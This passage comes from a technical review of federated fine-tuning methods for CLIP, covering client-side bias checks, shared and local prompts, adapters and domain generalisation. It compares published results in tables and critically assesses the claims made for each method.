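Clients can run further checks and return only a few numbers:

- **Accuracy before and after averaging.** Each client tests its local model and the new shared model on its own held-back images. A fall from 80% to 50%, as at client B, suggests that another client's bias has entered the model.
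- **Accuracy without one client.** The server averages the updates without client $i$, and the others test the result. Chang and Shokri used this comparison to measure each client's influence on the others' fairness gaps. It requires one extra model per client in every round, so a large federation could run it only occasionally or for groups of clients.
- **Variation in the features.** Each client computes the singular values of its feature covariance matrix. Many values near zero may indicate the narrowing that Wang, Shen and colleagues found, but a client with only two classes could produce the same pattern.
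- **Predictions from the background.** Each client masks the objects in some images and reports how often the model still names the original class with high confidence.

If clients train text prompts, the server can also inspect the resulting class vectors, because it has the text encoder. If the vector for "cow" moves much closer to the vector for "a field of grass" at one client but not at the others, that client may have learned to use grass to recognise cows. This check needs no images, but it works only for shortcuts that somebody thinks to describe in words.

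These checks reveal less than sharing the images would, but they still carry some privacy risk, because updates can reveal information about the training data. Some federations encrypt updates so that the server has access only to their sum. The server then cannot compare individual clients, so the checks that clients run themselves matter more.

If every client photographs its cows on grass, all the updates train the model to associate cows with grass, and local accuracy remains high. Masking the cows or testing on images from outside the federation can reveal this shortcut, but comparing clients cannot.

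## Choosing what clients train, share and keep

A client's bias can reach the shared model only through what the client sends. A federation can therefore limit the harm by choosing which part of the model clients train and which trained parameters they keep private, but clients then also learn less from each other. The methods in this section all start from CLIP and leave its pretrained weights unchanged, but they perform very differently on classes and domains that were in no client's data.

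### Language prompts and vision prompts

Training a language prompt moves the class vectors, while training a vision prompt moves the image vectors. In their study of federated prompts, Wang and colleagues trained each kind separately with federated averaging. On CIFAR-100 with label skew, vision prompts reached 79% to 80%, compared with 75% to 77% for language prompts. When clients held different domains, language prompts usually did better:

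| Dataset | Untouched CLIP | Language prompts | Vision prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 82.3% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Office31 (office objects from three photo sources) | 75.8% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| DomainNet | 73.7% | 79.3% | 79.4% |

Language prompts scored higher than vision prompts in 11 of the 13 domains. They did clearly worse only on DomainNet's quick drawings, where they scored 44.6% and vision prompts scored 48.8%.

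Wang and colleagues conclude that vision prompts suit label skew and language prompts suit domain shift, but their results give some reason to doubt this. On CIFAR-100, vision prompts led by 3.5 points under the strongest skew and 3.2 points under the weakest, so skew can hardly be the main cause of their lead. When the team added label skew to the domain-shift tests, language prompts stayed ahead on Office-Home and Office31.

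The images may matter more, because CIFAR-100's photographs measure only 32 × 32 pixels and, of the two prompts, only the vision prompt can adjust the image encoder to such blurry input. The vision prompts were probably also much larger, with 16 vectors in each of nine layers. That makes about 110,000 numbers if every layer has its own set, against 8,192 for the language prompt. The team used a single random seed, so differences of a point or less could be chance. Clients also held data from every test domain, so these results don't measure how well either prompt works on an unseen style.

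In the same study, clients' updates to vision prompts were more alike than their updates to language prompts in both settings, but vision prompts performed better in only one. High agreement between updates is therefore not a good reason to prefer a method, though low agreement can be a sign of client bias.

Training both prompts together gave the best average in all six tests that combined domain shift with label skew, beating the better single prompt by 0.5 to 1.5 points. It takes more computation, because a client with a vision prompt has to run the image encoder again at every step. A language prompt is a reasonable first choice, and vision prompts are worth adding if the clients' images look unlike ordinary web photographs.

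### Training each encoder in a different place

Images are private but class names usually aren't, so the server can train the text encoder itself. Ma, Cheng and Xu (2026), in *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning*, use this in a method called FedDTL. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends every client one text vector per class and the shared low-rank update for the image encoder.
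2. Each client trains its copy of the update so that its image vectors move towards the text vectors of their classes. The text vectors stay fixed.
3. The client returns the update, together with the vectors of its images and their labels.
4. The server averages the updates by number of images. It then trains a low-rank update for the text encoder on the image vectors from all clients.

The text side thus trains on pooled data, so if one client's examples shift the vector for "cow" towards pasture, the other clients' cow examples counteract the shift. The image side still depends on averaging, but all clients train it towards the same text vectors.

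After some rounds, clients switch from ordinary training to reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward. The client adds small random noise to an image vector three times and classifies each noisy copy. A correct answer earns $r_j = 1$ and a wrong one earns 0. The client then compares each reward with the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two copies are right and one is wrong, the values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so training makes the correct class more likely. If all three are right, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards do not change the model. Ordinary training would keep raising the model's confidence on such an image. Not reinforcing answers on easy images may be why the second stage harms performance on new classes less. A further penalty keeps the model close to a mixture of the first stage's final model and the latest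 shared model.

Ma and colleagues tested FedDTL on nine datasets with five clients that had no classes in common. The table compares it with PromptFL, which averages the clients' language prompts.

| Method | Clients' classes, 16 images per class | New classes, 16 images per class | Clients' classes, all images | New classes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 79.6% | 82.0% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
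| PromptFL | 82.2% | 79.8% | 63.0% | 48.5% |
| FedDTL | 89.6% | 83.0% | 91.6% | 77.7% |

More data made PromptFL much worse. When clients train on all their images, they take many more local steps per round, and their prompts drift further apart. FedDTL did far better than PromptFL, but with all images it also fell 4.3 points below the untouched model on new classes. Most papers on federated prompts use 8 or 16 images per class, so their results may not apply to a hospital with thousands of scans.

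Tests on seven of the datasets show the effect of each idea. When clients used all images and shared no classes, plain averaging of low-rank updates scored 58.1% on the clients' classes. Training the text encoder on the server raised the score to 86.7%, and adding the reinforcement stage raised it to 90.6%. The reinforcement stage alone lowered the score from 58.1% to 47.9%, though it helped with new classes. The server-trained text encoder is therefore the essential part when clients' classes differ.

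The drawback is that clients send out a vector for each image. With 512 four-byte numbers per vector, 10,000 images add about 20 megabytes to a round, compared with 33 kilobytes for a language prompt. Sending only a fifth of the vectors changed accuracy little. Adding noise to them lowered accuracy on the clients' classes by only 0.2 points in the hardest setting, while sending a few averages per class lowered it by 9.7. These tests did not measure how much an attacker could still recover from the vectors, which a hospital should find out before choosing this method.

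### One fixed prompt for every class

PromptFL, the federated version of CoOp, is the baseline in most comparisons. Its shared prompt comes before every class name, including names that no client trained on. In FedCLIP, clients train and share a small adapter that adjusts the image vectors from the frozen encoder, and the texts stay unchanged.

*FedMVP* (Singha, Roy et al., 2025) compared these methods on nine datasets. Each client had up to 20 classes that no other client had, with eight images per class. Compared with no adaptation, PromptFL raised accuracy on the training classes from 70.5% to 74.5% but lowered it on new classes from 75.8% to 71.7%. The harmonic mean of the two stayed at 73.1%, so by this measure the clients gained nothing from training. FedCLIP scored 71.0% on the training classes and 75.1% on new ones, almost the same as no adaptation.

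### Generating the prompt from class names

FedTPG tries to avoid PromptFL's losses by training a network that writes the prompt. The network receives the class names as input, so a new name can lead to a different prompt. Prasad and Pant (2026), in *Replication Study*, describe the steps:

1. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns the class names into vectors.
2. Four trainable query vectors attend to these class vectors. If $Q$ holds the queries, and $K$ and $V$ hold two projections of the class vectors with $d$ numbers each, the result is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. Each query thus collects a weighted mix of what the class names contain.
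3. A further small network turns the four results into four prompt vectors.
4. The frozen text encoder reads the prompt vectors followed by the class name and produces the class vector, which the model compares with the image vector as usual.
5. The client adjusts only the generator and sends it to the server, which takes a plain average.

Suppose clients have trained the generator on "cow" and "horse", and a user later adds "camel". The vector for "camel" probably lies close to the other two, so the generator can produce a prompt that suits a large animal. PromptFL would use the same prompt whatever class the user added. The generator has about 1.5 million weights, so a client sends about 6 megabytes per round at four bytes per weight.

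Prasad and Pant reproduced FedTPG's published scores by testing its released, already trained generator on six of the nine original datasets. It scored 74.6% on the training classes and 76.0% on new ones, compared with 74.5% and 76.2% in the original paper. The largest difference on any dataset was 1.2 points, on new texture classes.

Their broader claim, that the replication confirms better generalisation than with fixed prompts, goes further than the evidence. They did not repeat the training, so we don't know how much a second run would differ, and they ran no fixed-prompt method for comparison. They point out that accuracy was 1.4 points higher on new classes than on training classes, but the new classes are easier. In the tests of Singha and colleagues, even the untouched model scored 5.3 points higher on them.

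Those same tests provide better evidence for the generator, since FedTPG scored 76.0% on new classes and PromptFL scored 71.7%. But FedTPG beat the untouched model by only 0.2 points on those classes. It seems to prevent most of the damage from prompt training without improving results on new classes much. It also depends on informative class names. Texture names such as "braided" gave poorer results on new classes than on training classes, and a shop's internal product codes would probably give the generator no useful information.

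### Adding the image to the generator

Class names don't show whether an image is a photograph or a sketch, so FedMVP also gives its generator the image. GPT-4o first lists attributes for each class, such as an exceptionally long neck for a giraffe, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into vectors. The image's patches act as the queries, and the attributes supply the keys and values. A patch showing legs can attend to "four legged", and this link remains useful for a new four-legged animal. The generator produces four vision prompts, which enter the frozen image encoder along with the patches.

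Training combines the usual classification loss with a second loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + 10\left(1 - \cos(z, z')\right),$$

where $z$ is the image vector with the prompts and $z'$ is the vector of an altered copy of the image. This keeps the prompts from moving an image far from its pretrained position.

The next table gives the results of Singha and colleagues. For the last column, they left out one domain at a time on five datasets, including PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet.

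| Method | Own classes | All training classes | New classes | Harmonic mean | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 76.7% | 70.5% | 75.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% |
| FedOTP | 74.8% | 65.2% | 57.0% | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| FedCLIP | 76.9% | 71.0% | 75.1% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| PromptFL | 81.8% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 66.8% |
| FedTPG | 80.8% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| FedMVP | 81.9% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 73.0% |

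The harmonic means here combine accuracy on all training classes with accuracy on new classes. The paper prints higher values, which match a mean that also includes the clients' own classes. FedMVP leads in every column, and only FedMVP and FedCLIP beat the untouched model on unseen domains. FedTPG lost 5 points there, which is consistent with class names containing no style information. When the clients trained on ImageNet and testing used ten other datasets, FedMVP averaged 67.6%, FedTPG 65.3% and the untouched model 65.1%.

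Some of FedMVP's gain may come from the attributes alone, because FedMVP adds them to the class texts and also feeds them to the generator. A fair test of the generator would compare FedMVP with the untouched model given the same texts.

FedMVP sends about twice as many numbers as FedTPG in a full round but needed nearly ten times fewer rounds to converge. Once a client's training loss starts below 0.5, it trains and sends only low-rank updates of the generator, which are about 267 times smaller. In use, the generator has to run for every image, and someone has to check the language model's attributes for errors.

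### Mixing a shared prompt with a local one

So far, every client ends up with the same model. PromptFolio gives each client two language prompts, a shared one that the server averages and a local one that never leaves the client. If $w_k(p)$ is the vector of class $k$ with prompt $p$, client $i$ uses

$$w_k^{(i)} = (1 - \theta)\, w_k(p_{\text{shared}}) + \theta\, w_k(p_i),$$

where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\theta = 0$ this is PromptFL, and at $\theta = 1$ each client is on its own.

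The theory behind PromptFolio borrows from investment. Two independent assets with the same expected return carry less risk together than apart. Likewise, suppose both class vectors contain the same useful signal plus independent errors with variances $\sigma_s^2$ for the shared prompt and $\sigma_i^2$ for the local one. Mixing leaves the signal unchanged and gives an error variance of

$$(1-\theta)^2 \sigma_s^2 + \theta^2 \sigma_i^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \theta^* = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

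With error variances of 1 and 4, the best $\theta$ is 0.2 and the mixture's variance is 0.8, so mixing in a local prompt with four times the error variance still improves the result slightly.

The assumption of equal signal is plausible for the client's own classes but not for new ones. A prompt trained only on cows and horses may contain hardly any useful signal about camels, and its errors all favour the classes the client trained on. Mixing then weakens the signal and adds a bias that averaging cannot remove.

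FedOTP also combines a shared and a local prompt. It matches the prompts with different parts of the image using optimal transport, a way of matching two sets with the smallest total distance between matched items. The local prompt can then specialise in what is particular to the client's images.

### High accuracy at home and low accuracy elsewhere

Methods with local parts often look best when each client tests on its own data. Abdisarabshali, Nadimi and colleagues (2026), who proposed the method *BLEND*, also tested each client's final model on new classes. They used ten datasets and ten clients, with extreme label skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01).

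| Method | Client's own data | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 68.2% | 73.9% |
| PromptFL | 78.8% | 70.0% |
| PromptFolio | 85.8% | 50.8% |
| FedOTP | 85.9% | 32.6% |
| BLEND | 92.9% | 74.6% |

FedOTP scored 7 points higher than PromptFL on the clients' own data but 37 points lower on new classes, where it classified less than half as many images correctly as CLIP does without further training. A team that tested only on the clients' own data would have chosen FedOTP.

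Ma and colleagues found an even sharper contrast for pFedMMA, which personalises adapters in both encoders around a shared projection. When clients trained on all their images and had no classes in common, pFedMMA had the highest accuracy of any method on the clients' own classes, at 98.3%. It scored 31.5% on the classes of all five clients together and 45.3% on new classes, compared with 79.6% and 82.0% for the model without fine-tuning.

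Scores like 98% can be easier to reach than they seem. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has only five training classes in the tests of Abdisarabshali and colleagues, so under extreme skew many clients probably hold images from mostly one class. A model that always predicted that class would be almost perfect on the client's own data, where FedOTP scored 100%. Some apparent personalisation may therefore be knowledge of the local class mix, which becomes harmful as soon as the mix changes.

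FedOTP's results also depend heavily on the test. In the comparison by Singha and colleagues, it scored below the untouched model even on the clients' own classes. Their splits and numbers of images differed from those in the FedOTP paper. With local prompts, testers must also choose whose prompt to use for a class that no client has seen.

Local prompts can still be useful. If a factory will only ever sort the same 12 parts in front of the same camera, accuracy on its own data is the right measure. If clients' classes may change, the federation should test each client's final model on classes from outside that client's data before releasing it.

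### Personalising vision and sharing text

BLEND keeps most of the benefit of personalisation without the collapse on new classes. Clients train small adapters in every layer of both encoders and share them through federated averaging. Each client also trains one local adapter at the end of the image encoder, which adds a correction $c$ to the general image vector $z$. The final vector is a mixture of the general and the personal version:

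$$(1 - \gamma)\,z + \gamma\,(z + c) = z + \gamma c$$

With the chosen $\gamma = 0.09$, the model adds 9% of the correction. This can still have a large effect, because the formula doesn't limit the correction's size.

The training loss gives a weight of 0.8 to classifying correctly with the general vector $z$ alone and 0.2 to classifying correctly with the mixture, so the shared adapters have to work without the local one. In the earlier example of cows on grass, the local correction could hold what a client learns about pastures, but nothing forces the shortcut to stay out of the shared adapters.

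Abdisarabshali and colleagues justify the local adapter's place by noting that a caption made from an image cannot contain more information about the scene than the image does. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the image side is the better place for personalisation. Their experiments are more convincing:

| What the clients share | Client's own data | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Text and vision adapters (BLEND) | 92.9% | 74.6% |
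| Text adapters only | 93.8% | 67.3% |
| Nothing | 89.1% | 69.7% |

Keeping all vision adapters local raised accuracy on clients' own data by one point but lowered it on new classes by 7. Sharing nothing lowered both scores, so clients benefited from each other even on their own data. Sharing the final adapter as well raised accuracy on new classes to 75.4%, but considerably reduced it on clients' own data.

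On new classes, BLEND averaged only 0.8 points above the untouched model, and it scored lower on four of the ten datasets. Its main benefit is therefore a gain of nearly 25 points on clients' own data, with little or no loss elsewhere. Clients send about 507,000 numbers per round, but a smaller version with 6,400, fewer than the 8,200 in PromptFL's prompt, still scored 91.0% and 73.4%.

The best $\gamma$ changed with the number of clients and the degree of skew, so each federation would have to tune it. In the main tests the clients differed in their class mix but not in the style of their images, so BLEND's results are good evidence about new classes but provide little evidence about new domains.

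### Rotating each client's image vectors

Some developers offer an image encoder only as an online service, and clients then cannot insert prompts or adapters. FedOT works with the output vectors alone. Kong, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized and Personalized Federated Learning with Black-Box Foundation Models via Orthogonal Transformations*, give each client $i$ a local matrix $W_i$ that transforms its image vectors, and all clients a shared classifier $C$ with one row per class. The prediction for an image vector $z$ is

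$$P(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(s\, C\, \frac{W_i z}{\|W_i z\|}\right),$$

where $s$ is a constant that does the job of $1/\tau$ in CLIP. The classifier can start from CLIP's class texts. Only $C$ goes to the server, which is 33,280 numbers for the 65 classes of Office-Home.

The matrix $W_i$ must be orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths and angles. To guarantee this, the client trains an unrestricted matrix $X$ and computes

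$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(X - X^\top), \qquad W_i = (I + R)(I - R)^{-1}.$$

In two dimensions, for example, $R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ gives $W_i = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$, a rotation by about 53 degrees. If a client's scanner shifts all of its scans slightly to one side in CLIP's space, a rotation can turn them towards the shared classifier. The rotation does not change how similar any two images are, so the client cannot distort the pretrained features to fit its few images.

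Kong and colleagues also offer a theorem about conflict between clients. If $g_i$ is the gradient of client $i$'s loss with respect to the shared classifier, then

$$\|g_i - g_j\| \leq 2s\left[\kappa(W_i) + \kappa(W_j)\right].$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch that a matrix applies. It is at least 1, and equals 1 for an orthogonal matrix, so orthogonality gives the lowest bound, $4s$. But this doesn't show that orthogonality reduces conflict, because two gradients can never differ by more than $2\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.8s$, whichever invertible matrices the clients use. This limit holds because the prediction scales every transformed vector to length 1, and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}$.

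The experiments are a better guide. The team left out one domain at a time and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table includes FedOT, the same method without the orthogonality rule, and a version that rotates separate blocks of the vector independently.

| Held-out domain from | Untouched CLIP | PromptFL | Any matrix | FedOT | FedOT with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 48.2% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
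| PACS | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Office-Home | 79.2% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 80.6% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 19.1% | 37.5% | 29.9% | 29.6% | 37.9% |

Orthogonality clearly helped on handwriting and made little difference elsewhere. Using blocks, which leave each client fewer free parameters, helped on handwriting and wildlife. However, the number of blocks is another setting that a team has to choose without looking at the held-out domain. The block version averaged only 0.7 points more than PromptFL on unseen domains. Its advantage was larger on domains that clients held, at 88.6% against 85.0%.

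PromptFL's good results here seem to contradict those of Singha and colleagues. On wildlife-camera images, it scored 18 points above the untouched model in Kong and colleagues' study but 9 points below it in Singha and colleagues'. How the teams split the data among clients is a more likely reason than their use of different sizes of CLIP. Kong and colleagues gave each client its own domain, whereas Singha and colleagues divided the classes among the clients as well as the domains. A shared prompt appears to work when clients' images differ in style but fail when their classes differ. PromptFL's collapse in the tests of Ma and colleagues, where clients had no classes in common, is consistent with this.

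Kong and colleagues also treated individual writers as clients and measured accuracy on five writers who had not taken part in training. With 75 training clients, FedOT reached 71.2% and PromptFL reached 65.3%. PromptFL had reached 73.5% with 40 clients. The sample of new writers is small, but new clients are a realistic case that most of these studies leave out.

A new client has no trained rotation, so it has to start without one, even though the classifier was trained on rotated vectors. New classes are even harder to handle because FedOT's classifier has no row for them, and a row made from CLIP's text vector may not fit a client that rotates its image vectors.

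### Adapting without training

TOFA, short for training-free one-shot federated adaptation, needs no gradient steps on the clients or the server. Clients run the frozen model, summarise the image vectors of each class and exchange the summaries once. TOFA combines predictions from these summaries with predictions from class texts, and adjusts their relative weight.

In a simple version, each client averages its image vectors for every class and sends the server each average with the number of images in it. If one client has 30 cows and another has 10, the server weights their cow averages by 0.75 and 0.25. The result is exactly the average over all 40 images, so uneven class mixes cause no drift. For 65 classes, a client sends 33,280 numbers once, about as many as it would send in four rounds of PromptFL.

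If the frozen CLIP encoder maps two kinds of tissue to the same point, no summary of its features can separate them. An average over photographs and sketches may also lie between the two groups and match neither well. Sharing averages also raises a privacy concern, because a client with only one image of a class would share that image's vector.

### The options side by side

The choice depends mainly on whether clients share their classes and on whether new classes will appear after training.

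| Method | What clients train | What clients send | What it is good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | One language prompt | The prompt | Clients with the same classes and slow connections | Loses accuracy when clients' classes differ, and more so with much local data |
| Vision prompts | Vectors in the image encoder | The vectors | Images unlike ordinary web photographs | Needs more computation than a language prompt |
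| FedCLIP | An adapter on the image vectors | The adapter | Cautious adaptation | Often hardly improves on the untouched model |
| FedTPG | A generator that reads class names | The generator | New classes with informative names | Has no information about style |
| FedMVP | A generator that reads the image and class attributes | The generator, later only low-rank updates | New classes and new domains | Runs for every image and depends on the attributes |
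| FedDTL | Low-rank updates to the image encoder, while the server trains the text encoder | The updates and image vectors | Different classes and much local data | Image vectors leave the client |
| PromptFolio and FedOTP | A shared and a local prompt | The shared prompt | Clients whose classes stay the same | Can collapse on new classes |
| BLEND | Adapters in both encoders and a local image adapter | The adapters in the encoders | High accuracy at home while new classes may appear | Needs tuning for each federation |
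| FedOT | A local rotation and a shared classifier | The classifier | Encoders that clients cannot open | Fixed list of classes, and no trained rotation for new clients |
| TOFA | Nothing | Summaries, once | Weak devices and few exchanges | Cannot repair weak features |

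## Preparing for domains and objects that no client holds

Suppose the clients in a federation have trained a model on photographs, paintings and clip art of cows, horses and camels. The model then receives a pencil sketch of a cow, which it should label as a cow, and a photograph of a tractor, which it should reject. No client has any pencil sketches or any images of tractors. The clients can prepare only with their own images, with text, and with what CLIP learned in pretraining.

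Researchers call the first task federated domain generalisation. *Federated Domain Generalization via Prompt Learning and Aggregation* (2024) defines its aim as a shared model that works well on a domain no client holds. Most of the test domains below are probably new to the clients but not to CLIP, because its pretraining data included many drawings and paintings.

### Imitating the styles of other clients

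When a client has only clip art and no sketches to train on, FaST-PT uses texts the client can write, such as "a sketch of a tiger", to turn the image vectors of its clip art into imitations of sketch vectors. *Multi-Modal Style Transfer-based Prompt Tuning for Efficient Federated Domain Generalization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents the method, assumes that each client holds one domain and that all clients know a short description of every training domain.

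For each of the other domains, the client trains a small network $Q$ that changes an image vector $z$. To turn clip art into sketches, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_A = 1 - \cos\left(Q(z) - z,\; T_{\text{sketch}} - T_{\text{clip art}}\right),$$

where $T_{\text{sketch}}$ is the vector of "a sketch of a tiger" and $T_{\text{clip art}}$ that of "a clipart of a tiger". The loss is 0 when the image vector moves in the same direction as the text vector. Suppose the two texts differ by (0, 0.5) and the image vector is (0.8, 0.1). Moving the image vector to (0.8, 0.6) gives a loss of 0, but so does moving it to (0.8, 5), because the cosine ignores distance. A second loss, with equal weight, therefore requires CLIP to recognise the changed vector as a tiger.

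The client then trains three things:

- **A shared prompt** learns from the real and the imitated vectors. The server averages it in every round.
- **A domain prompt** learns only from the client's real images. An extra loss keeps it close to the written description of the domain and away from the shared prompt. The client sends it once, after the last round.
- **A domain classifier** learns to recognise the domain of an image vector. The server averages it in every round too.

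For a test image, the domain classifier divides a total weight of 1 among the training domains. A sketch might get 0.6 for clip art, 0.3 for paintings and 0.1 for photographs. The model mixes the three domain prompts in these proportions and adds the shared prompt. It then encodes the class names with the resulting prompt and picks the class nearest to the image. It repeats this encoding for every image. Chen and colleagues found that the model needed only about 10% more computation than one without these parts, but none of their tasks had more than ten classes.

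The client keeps its images, the imitated vectors and the networks that imitate styles, and uploads about 5,000 numbers per round. Each network has about 590,000 weights, and a client needs one for every other domain. In a federation of 50 hospitals, each with a different scanner, every hospital would need 49 networks.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested each version on PACS, leaving out one domain at a time:

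| Version | Average accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|
| Shared prompt only | 92.6% |
| Shared prompt and imitated styles | 94.4% |
| Shared and domain prompts, no imitated styles | 97.1% |
| Full method | 98.2% |

The domain prompts contribute more than the imitated styles. This matters for hospitals, because "a scan from scanner B" probably gives CLIP no useful direction for moving a vector. Giving the clients the description of the unseen domain in advance added only 0.3 points, although there was little room for improvement.

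The version with only a shared prompt is almost the same method as PromptFL, and the two have nearly equal averages on PACS, but on sketches it scored 93.6% and PromptFL scored 83.8%. A gain of a few points on one domain is therefore weak evidence for a method, even though each figure is an average of three runs.

### Generating a prompt for an unseen domain

FaST-PT can only mix the domain prompts that clients have sent. FedDSPG instead trains a network that produces a new prompt for each image. The method, from Wu, Qu and colleagues' *Federated Domain Generalization with Domain-specific Soft Prompts Generation* (2025), has two steps.

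First, each client trains a prompt of eight vectors, four for general context and four for its domain $d$:

$$[v_1, \ldots, v_4, u_1^d, \ldots, u_4^d, \text{CLASS}]$$

Second, the client trains a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ against each other. The generator receives an image vector $f(x)$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and produces prompt vectors. The discriminator receives an image vector with either a prompt $p$ from the first step or a generated one, and estimates the probability that the prompt came from the first step:

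$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log D(p \mid f(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(\epsilon \mid f(x)))\right)\right]$$

If the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a prompt from the first step and 0.2 to a generated one, the value is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 ≈ −0.33. If it cannot distinguish them and assigns 0.5 to both, the value is about −1.39. Training the generator to lower this value makes its prompts more like those that clients learned directly.

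In every round, clients send their prompts and generative models to the server. The server averages the generative models. Prompts from different domains differ a lot, so a plain average can change them abruptly. The server therefore mixes successive versions of the prompts so that they change gradually.

At test time, the generator produces a prompt from the image vector, and the text encoder combines that prompt with each class name. This can work for a sketch if its vector lies between those of clip art and paintings. But the generator was trained only on prompts for the training domains, so it may not produce a useful prompt for an image far from all of them. The noise can also change the prompt, and perhaps the answer, from one run to the next, so a team that needs repeatable answers should hold the noise constant.

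On Office-Home, FedDSPG averaged 85.3% on the unseen domain, compared with 83.6% for FedTPG and 82.3% for PromptFL. Its score fell to 82.5% without the generator and to 84.6% without the domain-specific vectors, so most of the gain comes from the generator.

The 1.7-point lead over FedTPG is small enough that poor tuning could erase it. Wu and colleagues tried eleven values of the coefficient that controls how gradually the prompts change. Accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 85.3%, and their main result equals the highest figure. A federation would have to choose the coefficient without data from the unseen domain.

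Wu and colleagues also trained on DomainNet and tested on other datasets. FedDSPG scored 79.8% on Office-Home and 93.0% on PACS, while FedTPG scored 75.6% and 90.7%. In the same paper, FedCLIP, which barely changes CLIP, scored 79.2% and 94.9%. FedCLIP had an easier task because it trained on the other domains of each test dataset, but the comparison suggests that learned prompts offer little when the whole dataset is new.

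### Grouping clients by domain

FedDCG keeps domains apart for longer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Joint Learning for Domain and Class Generalization*, designed it for images with both a new style and a new class. Its training alternates between two stages:

1. Clients with the same domain form a group and train a generator that turns class names into prompts, as FedTPG does. The server averages the generators only within each group.
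2. The generators stay fixed while clients train a global prompt and a prompt for their domain. The server averages each domain prompt over the clients that hold that domain.

Clients therefore send generators and prompts, and the server also has to know which domain each client holds.

For a test image, every group's generator contributes a prediction. The score of class $j$ is

$$s_j = \sum_m w_m \, \text{sim}(z, Z_{mj}) + w_g \, \text{sim}(z, Z_j),$$

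where $z$ is the image vector, $Z_{mj}$ represents class $j$ according to group $m$, and $Z_j$ represents it according to the global prompt. The weight $w_m$ reflects how similar the image is to domain $m$, and $w_g$ is the weight of the global prompt. FaST-PT mixes prompts before the text encoder reads them, whereas FedDCG mixes the similarities afterwards.

Here is an example with invented numbers for a cartoon of a camel, leaving out the global prompt:

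| Group | Weight | Similarity to "camel" | Similarity to "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Paintings | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Photographs | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The weighted scores are 0.256 for "camel" and 0.246 for "horse", so the answer is right. With equal weights, "horse" would score higher, at 0.250 to 0.247 for "camel". In one of the team's experiments, weighting by similarity gave 74.6% and equal weights gave 73.2%, so the real benefit was modest.

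Xu and colleagues trained on three domains of Office-Home or MiniDomainNet (a smaller version of DomainNet), leaving out a different domain each time. They tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A instead of the omitted domain. This differs from the ordinary leave-one-domain-out test, so the scores are not comparable with those of FaST-PT or FedDSPG.

| Trained on | Tested on | Averaged prompts | FedTPG | DiPrompT | FedDCG |
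|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniDomainNet | ImageNet-R | 63.4% | 64.9% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| MiniDomainNet | ImageNet-A | 53.6% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Office-Home | ImageNet-R | 61.4% | 62.9% | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| Office-Home | ImageNet-A | 39.4% | 40.8% | 43.7% | 45.1% |

FedDCG's second stage follows DiPrompT, an earlier method with one global prompt and one prompt per domain. DiPrompT beat FedTPG in every row, which agrees with the earlier evidence that class names alone give a generator no information about style. FedDCG scored 1 to 3 points higher than DiPrompT.

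A further experiment raises doubts about all of these methods. When FedDCG was trained on Office-Home with a sampling rate of 50%, and thus with less data, its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 70.3% to 48.2%. Untouched CLIP's accuracy doesn't depend on how much data the clients have, so the version trained on less data did worse than untouched CLIP unless full training had improved on CLIP by at least 22 points.

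### The margin over plain averaging and over untouched CLIP

The next table compares FaST-PT and FedDSPG with PromptFL, which simply averages the clients' prompts. All figures are averages over the unseen domains.

| Method | Dataset | PromptFL | Method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaST-PT | PACS | 92.7% | 98.2% | 5.5 |
| FaST-PT | VLCS | 80.8% | 85.5% | 4.7 |
| FaST-PT | Office-Home, 10 classes | 93.8% | 97.5% | 3.7 |
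| FaST-PT | DomainNet, 10 classes | 82.5% | 89.3% | 6.8 |
| FedDSPG | PACS | 96.7% | 97.4% | 0.7 |
| FedDSPG | Office-Home, 65 classes | 82.3% | 85.3% | 3.0 |
| FedDSPG | DomainNet | 71.3% | 75.6% | 4.3 |

(For FaST-PT on DomainNet, the table gives the mean of the six published domain scores, which is slightly above the printed average of 89.2%.)

FaST-PT's gains look larger, but its PromptFL baseline on PACS is weak. That baseline scored 4 points lower than in the FedDSPG comparison, even though FaST-PT's experiments used the larger ViT-L/14 encoder and FedDSPG's used ViT-B/16.

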